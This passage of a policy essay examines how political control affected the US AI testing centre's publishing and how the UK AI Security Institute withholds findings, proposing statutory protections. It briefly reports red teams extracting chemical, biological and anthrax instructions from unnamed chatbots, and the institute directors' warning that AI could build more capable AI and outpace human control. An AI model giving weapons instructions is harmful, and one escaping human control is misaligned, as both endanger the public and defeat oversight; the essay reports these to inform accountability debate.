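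METR's work for Anthropic shows what such influence can look like. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, though readers could see that something had been removed. Liam Byrne, an MP, raised the redactions with the prime minister, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

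Developers also report some government findings in the system cards they publish with new models. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US centre. The credits are good evidence of the institute's skill because the companies had no obligation to give them. The lack of credits for the centre is weaker evidence against it, since it may have reported flaws that the companies or the US government preferred to keep private. OpenAI had credited the centre with finding two flaws in 2025.

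### The order to stop publishing

Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June 2026 that the White House had reined in the US centre. A week earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on testing models' hacking ability. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration put the order into effect. The sources expected the centre to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

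The directive came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to keep the details of an attack secret, but a poor one for withholding overall scores, especially for models that anyone can download and test. Some officials suspected a simpler problem, that the order gave a new group work the centre already did.

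Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argues that open findings help other researchers and that the centre's reports had steered American businesses away from insecure Chinese models. Three weeks later the centre published its assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

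| Date in 2026 | What the administration did | What the centre published |
|---|---|---|
| About April | The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre | |
| 1 May | | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May | The Commerce Department removed a web page about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | |
| By 9 June | Officials told the centre to pause its public reports | |
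| 17 July | | Assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute |
| August | | Probably an evaluation of GLM-5.3 |
| October | The administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House | |
| By 8 November | Centre officials received a request to report informally to a White House office | |

The June pause was therefore either short or limited to certain models. The centre had never published an evaluation devoted solely to a closed American model, so outsiders could not have seen the effect of a ban on such reports. The dates alone can't prove the later halt either. By early December, 19 weeks had passed since the Kimi K3 assessment, but the centre had also gone 20 weeks without publishing an evaluation between December 2025 and May 2026. The evidence that somebody stopped the centre from publishing comes from journalists' sources.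 On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Questions from Congress

That story dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd had asked about it in June. The August questions were also partly about narrower issues raised by Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China. He wrote to Lutnick about the centre's lack of a permanent leader and its failure to keep publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). The centre had measured censorship in its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2, but not in its reports of May and July 2026. The change therefore began before the June directive, and a staff shortage could explain it as easily as an instruction could.

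Senators sent broader questions that month. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks the administration which agencies and officials evaluate the risks of models and decide who may use them, and what part the US centre plays. Members of the public are unlikely to find out who is in charge if senators have to ask.

The new testing process was no more open. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that many details remained confidential. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration still hadn't released its finished framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but Cairncross's office later refused to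 produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In October, Lofgren told Lutnick that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint suggests that members of the minority party can do little when a department ignores them. It is not evidence of a cover-up at the centre, because it covers the whole department.

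### Whether the centre gains from being closer to the president

The three officials in the October plan would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters, citing The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

In the November account, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That could be the October plan in practice or a looser arrangement. Informal reporting is harder for outsiders to check, because no public document sets out who may see a finding first or ask for changes. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but so far this is a fear about what might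 happen, and it rests on anonymous accounts of the new arrangement.

Supporters of the change can point out that the centre had little influence where it was. FedScoop reported that Kratsios has backed giving it more resources. He might argue harder for staff who answer to him. Other agencies may also pay more attention to testers who work near the president. The centre already has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, so access to the president could be useful to its leaders.

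Events in June weaken this argument. By then Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. The administration cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only days after the centre had apparently tested the model, and the centre's director had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Yet Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, business leaders and others. Cairncross had taken part in earlier White House discussions about Mythos, so the centre had a senior contact there but still had little influence.

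The money has not arrived either. The centre has a $10 million allocation and a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, with the loan spread over two years. Its funding this year is therefore about $15 million, far below the UK institute's. Even with more money, private influence would not replace publication, because a tester who briefs the president can change a decision, but voters and Congress will not know whether the president ignored the advice.

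### What NIST's neutrality protected

The centre came under political control despite NIST's reputation for neutrality. Axios reported in May that the Commerce Department had renegotiated the centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan. Lutnick had already used the centre's first DeepSeek report to declare American dominance.

Other parts of NIST kept working publicly during the same months. NIST reorganised its consortium in May and launched AITE, its hidden-data testing platform, in July. Those projects were probably at little risk, because officials are unlikely to worry about which model is best at analysing images of quantum dots. A report that an American model can break into company networks, however, affects national security and a powerful industry. NIST's tradition developed through work that most people could agree on,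 and it did little to protect a unit whose results could be controversial.

It did win the centre some defenders. Budd called NIST's experts a trusted resource for American AI companies, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to strengthen the centre shortly before the directive. This support may have helped limit the pause, since the report on GLM-5.2 was the kind of work on Chinese models that Budd had praised. But the administration may have planned to allow such reports all along.

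### What the UK institute keeps private

The UK institute also sits inside a government department and depends on ministers' permission. According to The New York Times, much of its research goes only to selected companies and parts of government. The institute told the newspaper that it had got AI systems to give instructions for making chemical and biological weapons, but its public reports on named models contain nothing about this.

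The newspaper's reporter watched the red team get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot and agreed not to name the product. Withholding the name makes sense while the weakness is unfixed, because naming the chatbot would tell attackers which one to use. Once the company has fixed the weakness, customers and people deciding which company to trust with the next model have a better claim to know about it.

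The institute could publish a yearly list of the models it has tested, with dates but no findings. Members of Parliament could then see whether it had tested a company's models repeatedly without publishing anything about them. The institute could add the results later, once they were no longer dangerous. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished result would help terrorists or merely embarrass a company or a minister.

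The institute has published some awkward material, including its incident report, which embarrassed the government as well as the institute. Cases in which it publicly contradicted a minister are harder to find. In 2025 ministers also removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit, two subjects on which it might have contradicted them.

### The directors' letter to the prime minister

The four-page letter de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026 is the best public evidence of how frankly the institute speaks to ministers. In a passage Burnham read to MPs the next day, the directors told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far it would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

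The directors also warned that AI could outpace human control. They put their names to this alarming judgement while admitting how uncertain they were, which was more candid than the neutral summaries officials often hide behind when they are unsure. As prime minister, Burnham could easily have kept the advice private, since no law obliged him to release it.

However, the directors' warning agreed with the prime minister's new policy and with at least some of the companies they test. Burnham told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking and that conversations about Britain's G20 presidency had been going on for some time. His office published his call for humans to stay in control of AI at 3.14 pm on 30 November and the directors' letter ten minutes later. He also said that people at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that they were worried and wanted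 governments to intervene.

A stronger test would be a letter telling the prime minister that his own policy was unsafe, for example because a government department was using a model with a serious flaw. The directors may have sent such advice before. If so, it is up to the prime minister whether anyone else reads it.

### Still fit for purpose?

In October 2026, Taylor asked in The House magazine whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Anthropic had launched a model without the institute the month before, and the government had only just announced that early testing would continue. Her article credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents.

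People who think the institute inadequate can point to its lack of regulatory power and its ignorance of how companies train their best models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers a useful test, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens. For real accountability, an overseer must be able to observe what somebody does, make them justify it, and impose consequences if the justification is poor. The institute can observe a lot about how a model behaves, but it can ask a company's engineers to explain themselves only if the company agrees, and the only consequence it can impose is to tell other people.

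That is a fair criticism of Britain's arrangements as a whole, but less so of the institute, which ministers set up to inform decisions rather than enforce them. The Treasury announced the extra £120 million the day after Taylor's article appeared, so it seems to have thought the institute worth keeping.

Burnham's proposals on 30 November went a little further. He wanted independent experts to check whether developers were managing risks, and suggested they might work inside the AI companies. Such experts could learn about dangers that arise during training, which the institute now mostly misses. They would also work every day among the people they were judging, in buildings the company controls, so the rules on who may edit their reports would matter even more.

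### What a law would protect

No law guarantees either body's independence. Burnham could move the UK institute to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 without an Act of Parliament, and a prime minister who found it annoying could shrink or close it. The institute publishes more freely than the US centre because recent British ministers have wanted it to.

Transformer argues that a statute would help protect the US centre from political influence and might attract more talent. The House bill to establish the centre in law would make it harder to close. But NIST is already established by statute, and officials still told the centre to stop publishing. A law would need to cover publication, perhaps by requiring the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed period while allowing it to put dangerous details in a secret annex. The law could also restrict the grounds for dismissing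 the director.

The House bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety testing. Those departments have relevant expertise, but the president appoints their secretaries too, so the White House could still influence the centre after a move.

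The Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts Britain's public finances, is a model for a more independent body. The law requires it to produce at least two forecasts a year, and the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. Chancellors often dislike the forecasts but can't block their publication. A similar law could require the AI Security Institute to report to Parliament on a fixed timetable, whether or not its findings suited the government.

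The comparison is imperfect because the Treasury has to give the forecasters the information they need, while AI companies share unreleased models voluntarily. A company that knew the institute had to publish might withhold its next model. A duty to publish would work better alongside a legal right of access, which neither body has.
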